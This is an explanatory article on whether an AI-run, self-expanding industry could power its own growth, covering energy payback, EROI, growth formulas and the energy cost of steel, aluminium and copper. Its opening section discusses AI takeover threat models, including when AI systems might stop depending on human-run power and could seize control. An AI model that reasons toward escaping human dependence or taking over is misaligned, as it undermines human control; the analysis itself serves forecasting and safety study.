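# Energy supply for self-expanding automated industry

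## The question and the units used to answer it

A self-expanding automated industry is a set of mines, factories and robots that AI systems run without human labour and that builds more mines, factories, robots and other equipment for itself. No such industry exists. Engineers have studied the idea for decades, at first mainly for use on the Moon. It has since entered the debate on advanced AI, because AI and robots may take over the industrial work that people do now. Every part of such an industry would use energy. Data centres and most factories now depend on power plants and grids that people operate, repair and supply with parts. Could an automated industry power its own operation and growth without this human labour, and if so, how fast could it grow?

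The answer bears on AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems seize control from humanity, because an AI that needs human-run power has a reason to keep people working. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also destroy itself, because it would lose the people who run its power plants and make the plants' spare parts. The AI could learn to do that work first, but the group thinks people would notice an AI practising grid maintenance or chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, since an AI without them need not care whether it survives. The AI would also need a chip industry to replace its chips, which the group estimates last five to seven years.

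Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-testing organisation METR, uses the same dependence as a forecasting milestone. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AIs and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. The definition includes maintaining the power supply. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that the milestone will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of fifty years. They mostly dispute robot hands, repairs and know-how, and hardly discuss energy. Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reaches a similar requirement by considering extinction risk. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including the ability to operate after society has collapsed.

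However, dependence on human-run power offers limited protection, because it gives an AI a reason to keep some people at work but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and hold control while people still did key physical tasks. Speed also matters, since Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) observes that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure.

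### What energy closure requires

The terms for an industry that meets its own needs come from a 1980 NASA study of factories that could copy themselves on the Moon, published as *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). The study sets out three conditions for full self-replication. Matter closure means that the system can make all its own parts and materials, information closure means that it can control all its own processes, and energy closure means that it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power its own construction. Energy closure has a slightly wider meaning here. An industrial system has it when it makes all the energy needed to run, maintain and enlarge itself, including the energy to build its power supply.

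A closed system in this sense still takes in sunlight and ore from outside, but it gathers them itself, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They also argue that the United States' factories, taken together, already prove that full closure of matter and energy is possible, since those factories can produce more factories like themselves. The argument is fair, but that industry is enormous and staffed by people, so the example doesn't show whether machines could do this alone or how small a system could do it.

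Energy closure has three parts, and it is easy to mistake one of them for the whole.

One part of the question is whether the factory produces enough energy in total. It does if its generators yield as much over a year as it uses. Many buildings with solar roofs meet this condition while selling power to the grid in summer and buying it back on winter nights. Without the grid connection, most of them would lose power every evening, even though they generate enough over the year.

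Another part is having power at the right place and time. Firming is the standard term for the equipment added to a solar or wind supply so that power is available when it is needed. Firming itself takes energy, sometimes a lot. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, models a Central European fleet of wind turbines and solar panels and finds that it delivers 10.7 to 16.0 times the energy invested in it if the timing of the power doesn't matter. Once hydrogen storage covers the seasonal gaps, the ratio drops to between 3.4 and 7.7. The NASA team faced a harder version of this problem because night on the Moon lasts about two weeks. One of its options was to use surplus daytime power to make oxygen and metals such as aluminium, and to burn them in generators after dark.

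The remaining part is making the power equipment itself. A remote mine with diesel generators has power where and when it needs it, but it makes neither the generators nor the diesel. The need to make power equipment influenced the NASA team's choice of power source. The team rejected a single large nuclear plant as too massive and too difficult to replicate, and chose solar cells. Each factory was to make its ordinary products and the extra solar capacity that its copies would require.

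A system that makes most of its own parts can seem more self-sufficient than it is. Early studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Merkle review, concluded that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest, known as "vitamin parts", had to come from outside. These are items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are very hard to make. Solar power has vitamin parts too. The inverters that turn a panel's direct current into alternating current contain power semiconductors, and they wear out well before the panels do. A base that could make panels but not inverters might have a large calculated energy surplus for years, even as it lost inverters it could not replace from its own production.

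### Power, energy and payback

Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so a machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 megajoules (MJ). An aluminium smelter needs a certain amount of energy for each tonne of metal, and a certain power at every moment to keep the metal in its cells from freezing.

A generator's rating is its maximum power, which for a solar panel means its output in strong sun under test conditions. The capacity factor is the generator's average output divided by that maximum. Beck puts the annual yield of well-placed panels in Central Europe at 1,050 to 1,350 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of rating. A kilowatt of capacity running constantly would produce 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, so the capacity factor is about 12 to 15 per cent. A smelter that draws a steady 100 megawatts would therefore need roughly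 650 to 830 megawatts of such panels to generate as much electricity as it uses in a year, not counting storage losses.

Embodied energy is all the energy that goes into making a thing, from mining to installation. Energy payback time is how long a generator must run to produce as much energy as it embodies. A generator that takes 100 units of energy to build and produces 10 units a day has a payback time of ten days. Everything it produces after that is surplus that can run other machines or build more generators, so payback time limits how fast an energy supply can grow.

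Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a system delivers over its whole life divided by the energy spent to build, run and replace it. If the small generator lasts 1,000 days and needs no upkeep, it delivers 10,000 units and has an EROI of 100. A version that takes the same energy to build and has the same daily output, but lasts only 30 days, has an EROI of 3. Both have a payback time of ten days. The longer life matters much less to an industry trying to double within months than to a power company, because energy that will arrive in three years cannot build anything today.

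EROI also does not show when the energy must be invested. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (IEA PVPS, 2021) gives a worked example for coal power. Each kilogram of coal burned requires an energy investment of about 2.4 MJ, of which 2.3 MJ goes to extracting, processing and delivering the coal and only 0.11 MJ to the power plant. The low EROI of coal electricity, 3.5 in this example, therefore reflects energy invested throughout the plant's operation, whereas a solar panel requires nearly all its energy investment before it produces anything.

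All these measures depend on where the analyst draws the boundary. The standard rules for solar power, in IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020), include materials, panels, mountings, cables, inverters, transport, foundations, maintenance and dismantling. They exclude commuting and office work, which an automated industry could do without. They also exclude batteries and back-up generators, which they treat as part of the wider grid, and include the panel factory's machinery only where data exist. In the present economy a factory's embodied energy is spread over many years of output, so omitting it causes little error. But for an industry that must build its own factories quickly and get through the night without a grid, the analysis has to count both the factory machinery and the batteries or generators.

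### Electricity or fuel

The payback time of the same equipment can also vary by a factor of two or three depending on how its output is measured. An analyst can count a solar panel's output as delivered electricity, meaning the electricity that reaches the user, or as primary energy, meaning the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. The primary energy figure is larger because power stations that burn fuel turn only about a third of its heat into electricity. Our World in Data's *Share of primary energy consumption that comes from oil* (2026) converts 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity into 263 terawatt-hours of primary energy, using a station efficiency of 38 per cent.

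Energy statistics have recently moved away from this practice. The Energy Institute, which publishes a widely used annual review of world energy, dropped fuel equivalents in 2025, and Our World in Data followed in August 2026. The new method counts a unit of solar electricity as one unit and counts nuclear power by the heat of the reactor. In an illustration from Our World in Data, the figure for the same solar output falls from 250 terawatt-hours to 100, while nuclear power comes to about 300.

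Solar payback studies still commonly use fuel equivalents. The formula in the IEA PVPS guidelines is:

payback time = embodied energy ÷ (annual electricity output ÷ grid efficiency − annual energy for upkeep)

Grid efficiency is the electricity the local grid delivers per unit of primary energy it takes in. Dividing the panel's electricity output by this figure gives the primary energy the grid would have to take in to deliver the same electricity. IEA PVPS works through the example of a ground-mounted silicon system with 18 per cent efficient panels and a 30-year life, on a fairly sunny site. The table gives the results per square metre for a grid efficiency of 0.3.

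| | Output as delivered electricity | Output as primary energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy invested (primary) | 3,130 MJ | 3,130 MJ |
| Lifetime output | 26,400 MJ | 88,000 MJ |
| EROI | 8.5 | 28 |
| Payback time | about 3.5 years | about 1.1 years |

The shorter payback time depends on the grid as well as the panel. If the grid's efficiency rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the primary-energy payback time of the same panel would lengthen from 1.1 to about 1.8 years. Primary-energy payback time is a reasonable measure of how much fuel a panel saves, but it makes little sense for an industry with no grid, where the panel replaces no power station.

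The longer figure is also flawed, because it divides primary energy by electricity. Part of the 3,130 MJ is fuel that power stations burned to supply the panel factory with electricity. A factory running on solar power would need only the electricity. If every input were electrical, the investment would be about 940 MJ and the payback time would return to 1.1 years. If every input were heat from fuel, and electric heaters had to replace it unit for unit, the payback time would be 3.5 years. With the primary energy split evenly between the two, it would be about 2.3 years. The real figure for an electrified industry is between 1.1 and 3.5 years, depending on how its factories make their materials.

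Even specialists can easily confuse the conventions. Beck defines EROI as electricity out over primary energy in, the convention behind the 8.5 in the table. He then supports installation-level values of 20 to 30 by dividing a panel's lifetime by published payback times of about one year. Under the IEA PVPS formulas, that division gives the primary-energy version of EROI, which corresponds to the 28. Beck's own values for large solar plants, about 15 to 18, rest on embodied energies that he chose to fit the published range. He also cites fuller inventories of around 3.5 to 4.0 megawatt-hours per kilowatt, but sets them aside because they cover more of the supply chain. Those would give an EROI of 8 to 10, close to the IEA PVPS result. The mixture of conventions probably explains part of the gap, and it suggests that Beck's starting point for solar power is too favourable.

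From here on, energy output means delivered electricity unless a figure is marked as primary energy. Embodied energies are harder to convert, because most are published as primary energy without the share of the input that was electricity. Payback times that compare these values with delivered electricity are therefore probably somewhat too long for an industry that runs entirely on electricity.

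## How payback time limits growth

If an industry builds new generators using only energy from its existing ones, their payback time limits how fast its energy supply can grow. Suppose a fleet of generators produces 100 units of energy a year and has a payback time of one year. A new generator that yields one unit a year then takes one unit to build. If all the output goes into construction, the fleet's capacity grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year. With a payback time of two years, each new generator takes twice as much energy to build, so the growth rate is 50 per cent.

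For any payback time T, spending the whole annual output E on construction adds E ÷ T of new annual output per year. The growth rate g is this addition divided by E, so:

g = 1 ÷ T

New generators immediately help build more, so growth compounds continuously. With a payback time of one year, the fleet doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

### Lifetime, reinvested share and lag

No real fleet could grow quite this fast, because generators wear out, some of their energy has other uses, and construction takes time. A fuller formula allows for all of this:

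g × T × exp(g × d) = f × (1 − exp(−g × L))

Here L is the lifetime of a generator. The reinvested share, f, is the fraction of the fleet's output spent on building more generators. The lag, d, is the time between spending energy on a generator and its first output. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The formula is an energy budget, with the energy needed for construction on the left and the energy available for it on the right. To derive it, let A be the annual output of the generators added each year, and suppose that A grows at rate g. If generators lasted forever, the fleet's total output would be A ÷ g. But they wear out after L years. Additions L years ago were exp(−g × L) times as large as they are now, so worn-out generators make up that fraction of all those ever built. The surviving fleet produces A × (1 − exp(−g × L)) ÷ g, and a share f of this goes into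 construction.

The other side of the budget is the energy used to build generators. The generators that start up now took A × T to build, but the energy used now goes into generators that will start up d years from now, when additions will be larger by a factor of exp(g × d). Current energy use for construction is therefore A × T × exp(g × d). Setting the two sides equal, cancelling A and multiplying by g gives the formula.

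The equation also shows when a fleet can grow at all. At very low growth rates, 1 − exp(−g × L) is approximately g × L. With full reinvestment and no lag, the two sides balance when T equals L, so growth is possible only if the generators last longer than their payback time. For generators that need no upkeep, L ÷ T is the EROI, so the condition is an EROI above one. If the industry reinvests only a share f, then f × L must exceed T. A fleet with a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 30 years must use a thirtieth of its output to replace generators that wear out. Lag reduces the growth rate but does not affect whether growth is possible.

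The table gives the doubling times for this fleet, in years.

| Reinvested share | No lag | Half-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The reinvested share matters most here. It could not reach 100 per cent, because a self-expanding industry would also need energy to run its mines and data centres and build its factories.

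The lag from construction and delivery matters more as payback times get shorter. A half-year lag lengthens the doubling time of a fully reinvesting fleet with a one-year payback by about 40 per cent. If the payback time were ten days, the same lag would lengthen the doubling time from seven days to about 59. An industry with very quick payback would therefore gain more from shortening the lag than from further savings in embodied energy.

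With full reinvestment and no lag, the ten-day-payback generators from the earlier EROI example double in 6.9 days if they last 1,000 days and in 7.4 days if they last only 30. Lifetime matters more when most of the output goes elsewhere. If 30 per cent is reinvested, the long-lived fleet doubles in 23 days, but the short-lived fleet shrinks because each generator reinvests only nine days of output over its life, less than the ten days of output needed to build a replacement.

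Generators with the same EROI can support different rates of growth, depending on when the energy must be invested. Suppose two kinds of generator each have a 30-year life and an EROI of 10. Building the first kind takes as much energy as it produces in three years, and running it takes none. Building the second takes only 0.3 years of its output, but upkeep uses 9 per cent of what it produces. With full reinvestment and no lag, a fleet of the first kind doubles in about two years and a fleet of the second in less than three months. For this reason, Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, proposed doubling time as a separate measure. They define it as the time a facility needs to accumulate enough energy to build another of equal output, after meeting its own upkeep and supplying a share to society.

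A journal version of the analysis, *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, concludes that the diffuse, intermittent flows of renewable energy severely limit how fast renewables can expand from their own output. The conclusion depends on embodied-energy estimates from around 2010, but the method works with any estimates.

### The nuclear debate of the 1970s

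Arguments about growth and net energy became prominent when governments were planning large nuclear programmes. In 1974 the American ecologist Howard Odum wrote that nuclear power ran mainly on a hidden subsidy of fossil fuel and "barely yields net energy", as Tyner (1985) recounts in *Net Energy Analysis of Nuclear and Wind Power Systems*. Odum was even more pessimistic about solar energy, which he thought could yield nothing beyond what forests and farms already provided without such a subsidy. If he had been right, no industry could have expanded on solar power alone. But modern panels have an EROI of 8.5 even by the lower IEA PVPS calculation, which counts only delivered electricity.

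The early figures were often unreliable. Slesser (1978), in *Energy Analysis*, recalls that some people seized on any number that made nuclear power look bad, and that unreliable ones stayed in circulation because analysts had no common basis for their calculations. The International Federation of Institutes of Advanced Study responded by bringing 24 specialists to Sweden for a week to agree on conventions. Analysts still differed on how to count the energy in uranium. Some treated it as an ordinary material with no energy content, some counted the heat that the reactor captured from it, and others counted all the energy that its fission could release. These choices changed the gross energy requirement of nuclear electricity but, by Slesser's definition, not its net energy.

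Much of the debate concerned single power stations. The British analyst Peter Chapman published an energy analysis of nuclear stations in 1975. *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) later criticised it for leaving out the energy needed to dismantle the stations. John Price addressed growth in his essay "Dynamic energy analysis and nuclear power", in *Non-nuclear futures* (Lovins and Price, 1976). A dynamic analysis takes the output of all the stations running in a given year and subtracts the energy going into those under construction. The result can be negative for years even if every station will eventually repay the energy invested in it many times over.

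The question also reached the British Parliament in April 1975, when Gwynfor Evans, a Welsh MP, asked what net energy profit the nuclear programme had made since 1965. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the minister put it at about 85 million tons of coal equivalent. He counted the primary energy saved by building and running nuclear stations instead of fossil-fuelled ones, which gives a larger surplus than counting delivered electricity would.

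According to Evans's question, nuclear power's share of British energy had risen from about 2 to about 4 per cent in ten years. If total energy use had stayed level, nuclear output would have grown by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, building a young fleet with no retirements would have absorbed all its output only if the payback time was about 14 years, or about ten years with a five-year lag. The programme was therefore probably well within its limit, unless British stations took an unusually large amount of energy to build.

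### Energy cannibalism

Pearce applied the same reasoning to a far larger expansion, asking whether nuclear power could replace fossil fuels fast enough to limit climate change. He argued that if nuclear power grew too quickly, new plants would "cannibalise" the output of existing ones, because building the new plants would use up the energy that was supposed to displace coal and oil. Later writers call this effect energy cannibalism.

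He starts from 349 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1999 and world energy use of 14.5 terawatts in 2004, which he expects to rise to 33 terawatts by 2050. Supplying all that growth would take 18,500 new reactors of one gigawatt each. Cutting emissions from existing energy use by 60 per cent would take another 7,481. The world would need to start up roughly 26,000 reactors in total, or 650 a year (1.8 a day) for 40 years.

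Pearce calculates that nuclear capacity would have to grow by 10.5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2050. To find out how much energy this would leave for other uses, he treats all the reactors as one large plant. If that plant grows by a fraction r each year, construction takes r × T of its annual output, and nothing remains once the payback time reaches 1 ÷ r. In his example, 20 per cent growth with a five-year payback leaves no surplus. At 10.5 per cent growth, a payback time above about 9.5 years would leave none. (The threshold is ten years if the same growth is expressed as a continuous rate.)

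Pearce cites payback estimates on both sides of this threshold, all from a 1985 study by Storm van Leeuwen. For ore containing 0.1 per cent uranium, they run from 1.5 to 12 years with Europe's energy mix and from 5.5 to 92 years with the American mix. For ore containing 0.01 per cent, the European range is 4 to 46 years, while the American range starts at 7 years and includes cases in which the plant never recovers the energy put into it. The high American figures are probably a poor guide to modern reactors because, as Pearce notes, American enrichment plants still used gaseous diffusion, which takes at least 24 times as much energy as centrifuges.

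His growth target of 10.5 per cent leaves out the 7,481 reactors meant to replace fossil fuels. It takes capacity to 18,849 gigawatts, which is the existing fleet plus the 18,500 reactors for new demand. Including the replacement reactors raises the required growth to 11.4 per cent and lowers the break-even payback time to 8.8 years. A larger error makes the target too high. The figures for world energy use measure the heat content of fuel, whereas the reactor ratings measure electricity. If each unit of electricity could replace three units of fuel, a third of the 18,849 gigawatts would be enough, the required growth would fall to about 7.5 per cent and the break-even payback time would rise to about 13 years.

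Pearce also counts all the energy a plant needs over its life, including fuel supply and dismantling, as if it were used in the year of construction. In a fleet growing by about 10 per cent a year, this greatly exaggerates the burden of the energy needed later. By the time a reactor needs fuel for its thirtieth year, the fleet is about 20 times as large and can supply that energy with a far smaller share of its output. His equation for the break-even point is sound, but his inputs do not establish that a nuclear expansion would reach it.

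Pearce was mainly concerned with greenhouse gases, for which he uses the same equation with emissions in place of energy. He acknowledges that the emissions problem would ease over time, because each new plant would be built with cleaner energy than the last. However clean the supply became, building each plant would still take energy, and an industry that powers itself has to supply that energy at every stage of its growth.

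In *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) extended the analysis to growing fleets of any energy technology. They distinguish a critical growth rate, at which the fleet yields no net energy, from a lower, optimum rate, at which it yields the most net energy. A fleet that exceeds the critical rate can look like an energy sink even though each generator in it performs well.

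A simple case shows why there is an optimal share of output to reinvest. Suppose a planner wants as much surplus energy as possible in year ten from long-lived generators with a two-year payback and no lag. If the planner reinvests nothing, the surplus in year ten equals the fleet's original output. Reinvesting half of each year's output gives a surplus of about six times the original output, and reinvesting 80 per cent gives about eleven times. Reinvesting everything gives the largest fleet but no surplus. An industry that needs energy for robots and computing faces the same choice between more energy now and much more later.

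### What the limit leaves out

Actual growth is usually far below the growth bound. Jarvis reports in *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* that world primary energy use has grown by about 2.5 per cent a year over the long run. At that rate it doubles in about 28 years, whereas generators with a one-year payback could in principle double in eight months. People use most of their energy for things other than building generators, and demand, money, permits and skilled workers limit how much new capacity they build.

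The formula includes none of these. Economists raised a similar objection in the 1970s. Slesser reports that one of them, Tjalling Koopmans, thought energy analysts' obsession with energy obscured the scarcity of land, water and copper. The objection is a good reason not to use payback time as a forecast. The bound still holds, because a copper shortage can slow a fleet's growth but cannot make its generators repay their energy sooner.

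Automation could remove labour as a constraint on growth. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of economic growth. In the model, a solar economy can shrink if the EROI of its panels cannot stay above a threshold slightly greater than one. If robots make the panels, and other robots use energy to make those robots, output per person can keep growing even without technical progress, but only if the energy used to produce more energy yields a large enough surplus.

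Growth can also exceed the bound if a sector borrows energy from outside. Kessides and Wade point out that manufacturers of energy equipment very rarely limit their factories to self-generated power. For example, if a fleet of long-lived solar panels with a three-year payback and no lag grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, construction uses 1.5 times the fleet's output. The grid makes up the difference, as it did for years while the solar industry was a net consumer of energy. While the panels supply 1 per cent of a grid's electricity, the shortfall is only 0.5 per cent of the total. If they supplied half of it at the same growth rate, the shortfall would be a quarter of the total, and other users would have to give up half of what the remaining power stations produce. Borrowing therefore becomes harder as the sector's share of the supply grows. An industry with no outside source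 can borrow only from energy that it has already stored.

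## Energy needed to make steel, aluminium, copper, cement and silicon

A generator's payback time depends on the energy it takes to build, and much of that energy goes into making a few materials. Steel and cement make up most of the weight of factories and foundations. Copper and aluminium carry electricity, and silicon is used to make most solar cells and the semiconductors in inverters. An industry without fossil fuel would have to make all five materials with electricity, or with fuels and chemicals it produces itself.

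The thermodynamic minimum for a material is the least energy any process could use to make it from its natural source. It follows from the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, which chemists have tabulated for most common substances. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron oxide. Splitting the oxide into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules for every 112 grams of iron, or 6.6 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. That is about 1.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne, since one GJ is 278 kilowatt-hours.

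The totals below are delivered electricity plus the heat content of any fuel, unless marked as primary energy. Figures without a named source are rounded engineering values or calculations from standard chemical data.

### Steel

Most steel starts in a blast furnace, a tall shaft filled from the top with iron ore and coke, which is coal baked without air until it is mostly carbon. Hot air enters at the bottom and burns the coke to carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore. The resulting liquid iron contains about 4 per cent carbon. A basic oxygen furnace then burns off most of this carbon with pure oxygen, leaving steel.

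The blast furnace uses more energy than any other step. Coal supplies 70 to 80 per cent of the energy for the blast-furnace route, electricity 10 to 15 per cent and natural gas 5 to 15 per cent, according to *Energy use in the steel industry*, published by the steelmakers' trade association, worldsteel. Up to three-quarters of the energy in the coking coal goes into the blast furnace. There the coke serves as fuel, removes oxygen from the ore, and holds up the column of ore so that gas can flow through it. The rest heats the plants that prepare the ore and the coke, or leaves the coke ovens as gas that the steelworks burns elsewhere.

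Making steel by the blast-furnace route took an average of 23.88 GJ per tonne in 2024, and the average over all routes was 20.95 GJ, according to worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* (2025). These totals appear to count electricity as primary energy. The figure for melting scrap in an electric furnace is 9.84 GJ per tonne, and electricity supplies 50 to 70 per cent of it. As delivered electricity, that share would be 1.4 to 1.9 MWh per tonne, about three times what such plants normally draw. Converting to delivered electricity at a power-station efficiency of about 37 per cent lowers the blast-furnace figure to roughly 22 GJ and the scrap figure to roughly 6 GJ. Mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials adds about 10 per cent of the total for the blast-furnace route, bringing it to about 25 GJ from mine to steel.

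The best blast-furnace plants need about 15 GJ per tonne of steel, excluding mining, which is a little over twice the thermodynamic minimum. The industry's average fell from about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s to 20.1 GJ in 2007, but worldsteel's figure for 2024 is slightly higher than that. The figures come from companies that chose to report and cover about half of world production. Small changes may therefore reflect who reported and how much steel each production route supplied, but the data show no large saving in the past two decades.

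Making steel from scrap takes much less energy than making it from ore because the oxygen has already been removed. An electric arc furnace melts the scrap with a current that arcs between graphite electrodes and the metal. Heating iron from room temperature and melting it takes about 0.37 MWh per tonne, and a typical furnace uses only a little more. Electric arc furnaces made 30.3 per cent of the world's steel in 2025, according to EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025* (2026), although some of them melt iron made from ore as well as scrap. Natural gas and coal still supply a good part of the energy for this route.

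A fast-growing industry would soon run short of scrap steel. Suppose it doubles in size every year and its equipment lasts ten years. The equipment wearing out now was built when the industry was about a thousandth of its present size, so it can supply only about a thousandth of the steel the industry now needs. Existing cars, bridges and buildings would supply much more, but the industry could melt them down only once. After that, nearly all its steel would have to come from ore.

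The most developed way to do this without coal is direct reduction with hydrogen. Hot gas removes the oxygen from solid ore, and an electric furnace melts the resulting iron. Many plants already do this with gas made from natural gas. With hydrogen, the reaction produces water instead of carbon dioxide:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Extracting a tonne of iron from ore with hydrogen takes 54 kilograms of the gas. An electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, uses about 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, or 2.8 MWh per tonne of iron. The reaction absorbs heat, so heating the gas and ore takes about another 0.3 MWh, and melting the iron takes about 0.5 MWh. The total is around 3.6 MWh, or 13 GJ, per tonne of liquid steel. Mining, ore preparation and rolling would bring it to about 16 GJ. Even though the electrolyser loses about a third of its electricity, hydrogen steel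 needs less energy than blast-furnace steel, but roughly ten times as much electricity.

Hydrogen steelmaking is not yet a routine commercial process. In May 2026, worldsteel reported that steelmakers were experimenting with it and that some new plants were under development. Yeptho and Maltais (2026) report that the pipeline of such projects slowed markedly in 2025. The main obstacle seems to be cost, since the individual steps all work. For example, natural-gas plants already run the same kind of shaft furnace on gas that is more than half hydrogen.

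Direct electrolysis would split iron oxide with an electric current instead of hydrogen. One version dissolves the ore in a bath of molten oxides at about 1,600 °C. Another deposits solid iron from a water-based solution below 100 °C. Developers aim for about 3 to 4 MWh per tonne, against a minimum of 1.8, so electrolysis may save little or no energy compared with hydrogen. Its advantage for a self-expanding industry could be simpler equipment, but both versions are still at the pilot stage.

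### Aluminium

Aluminium holds oxygen much more tightly than iron does. Splitting aluminium oxide takes at least 29 GJ, or 8.1 MWh, per tonne of metal. Producers make aluminium in two stages and use most of the energy in the second.

A refinery first extracts pure aluminium oxide, called alumina, from the ore, bauxite. It grinds the bauxite and dissolves the alumina in hot caustic soda under pressure (digestion). It then filters out the undissolved impurities, lets crystals of aluminium hydroxide form and heats them above 1,000 °C to drive off water (calcination). In Australia, refining takes about 11.5 GJ per tonne of alumina, according to the Australian Aluminium Council's *Australia Will Help Develop Low Carbon Alumina Refining Technologies For The World* (2026). Digestion uses 63 per cent of this energy, calcination 31 per cent, and pumps, fans and conveyors about 5 per cent.

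The world average is lower. AlCircle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption hit 1 million TJ in 2024* gives International Aluminium Institute figures of 1,188,250 terajoules of fuel for 138.59 million tonnes of alumina, or 8.6 GJ per tonne. A tonne of aluminium needs about two tonnes of alumina, so refining takes about 17 GJ per tonne of aluminium. The chemical minimum for turning hydroxide into alumina is well under 1 GJ per tonne, and the rest of the energy goes into heating large volumes of liquid and boiling off water.

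In the second stage, a smelter dissolves the alumina in molten fluoride salt at about 960 °C and passes a large direct current through it. Liquid aluminium collects at the bottom of the cell. The oxygen moves to blocks of carbon called anodes and burns them away as carbon dioxide. The electricity needed follows from the charge that each aluminium atom takes up:

electricity (MWh per tonne) = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

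Current efficiency is the share of the current that produces metal, usually about 94 per cent. The reaction needs only about 1.2 volts, because burning the carbon supplies part of the energy. Real cells run at slightly over 4 volts. The extra voltage pushes current through the salt and the electrodes, which generates the heat that keeps the bath liquid. At 4.2 volts the formula gives 13.3 MWh per tonne.

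Measured averages are close to this. Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) reports that smelters used an average of 13.4 MWh per tonne worldwide in 2015, and 12.9 MWh in China, where new, very large smelters had replaced old ones. These figures probably cover only the direct current used in the cells. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* has a second measure that adds losses in converting alternating to direct current and the electricity used for pollution control and other auxiliaries, but still excludes casting the metal and making the anodes. About 15 MWh per tonne, or 54 GJ, is therefore a reasonable figure for the whole smelter. The best cells use about 12 MWh of direct current per tonne.

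Smelting and refining together take about 71 GJ per tonne, which agrees with the World Economic Forum's estimate of around 70 GJ. This total excludes the energy content of the carbon anodes. A smelter consumes about 0.4 tonnes of carbon per tonne of metal, which would release another 13 GJ if burned as fuel. Including the anodes, primary aluminium takes about 84 GJ per tonne: 54 GJ of electricity, about 17 GJ of mostly heat, and 13 GJ of carbon used as a chemical agent. Recycled aluminium needs only about 5 per cent as much energy as primary metal, but a fast-growing industry would be short of aluminium scrap, just as it would be short of steel scrap.

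The smelter already runs on electricity, so the remaining problems are the refinery's heat and the carbon anodes. Companies are piloting electric boilers at refineries in Canada, Brazil and Ireland, according to the Australian Aluminium Council. These boilers are commercially available at low and medium pressures, but high-pressure versions are at an early stage. Alcoa is testing electric calcination in Western Australia, and Rio Tinto has begun building a pilot for calcination with hydrogen. Refineries could also use electric motors to compress waste steam until it is hot enough to reuse. Other industries do this widely, but no one has tested it in alumina refining.

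Steam compression could matter a lot because it recovers heat that would otherwise be wasted. Australia's alumina refineries use fuel at an average rate of about 6.2 gigawatts, assuming they produce 17 million tonnes a year at 11.5 GJ per tonne. The country's renewable energy agency estimates that low-emission technologies for these refineries would need 3 to 5 gigawatts of new, firmed renewable supply. The lower figure is plausible if much of the heat comes from recycled steam.

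The anodes now consist mostly of coke from oil refineries. Inert anodes, made of a material that does not burn, would remove the need for carbon. In November 2025 ELYSIS, a joint venture of Alcoa and Rio Tinto, started up a cell with inert anodes and a current of 450,000 amperes at a smelter in Quebec. This current is typical of modern cells and more than four times that of ELYSIS's 2021 prototype, according to CIM Magazine's *ELYSIS achieves commercial size cell milestone*. A cell at this current makes about 3.4 tonnes of metal a day. Fastmarkets' *Rio Tinto to install zero-carbon smelting technology ELYSIS at demonstration plant* reports that the demonstration plant is to produce up to 2,500 tonnes a year, with first metal targeted for 2027. World production of primary aluminium is about 70 million tonnes a year.

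Inert anodes would add roughly 3 MWh per tonne to the electricity needed to make aluminium if nothing else in the cell changes, because without carbon to burn, the reaction needs about 2.2 volts instead of 1.2. A better cell design might recover some of that. Alternatively, carbon anodes could be made with carbon from plants or carbon dioxide. Turning carbon dioxide into carbon takes at least 33 GJ per tonne of carbon, so the anodes for a tonne of aluminium would need at least 13 GJ, and in practice probably two or three times as much. Either way, making aluminium without fossil carbon would take more electricity than making it does today.

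### Copper

Extracting copper from its ore can release energy, unlike extracting iron or aluminium. The main copper mineral, chalcopyrite, is a compound of copper, iron and sulphur. Burning off the sulphur and oxidising the iron releases about 12 GJ per tonne of copper, so the thermodynamic minimum energy is negative. In a flash smelting furnace, burning fine copper mineral in oxygen-rich air supplies most of the heat needed to melt it.

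Most of the energy needed to make copper goes into getting the mineral out of the rock. If an ore contains 0.6 per cent copper and the plant recovers 85 per cent of it, producing one tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Trucks also have to move waste rock to reach the ore, often a tonne or two for every tonne of ore. The copper mineral sits in tiny grains, so the plant has to grind all 200 tonnes to something like fine sand before it can separate the grains by flotation. In flotation, chemicals make the copper grains stick to air bubbles and rise.

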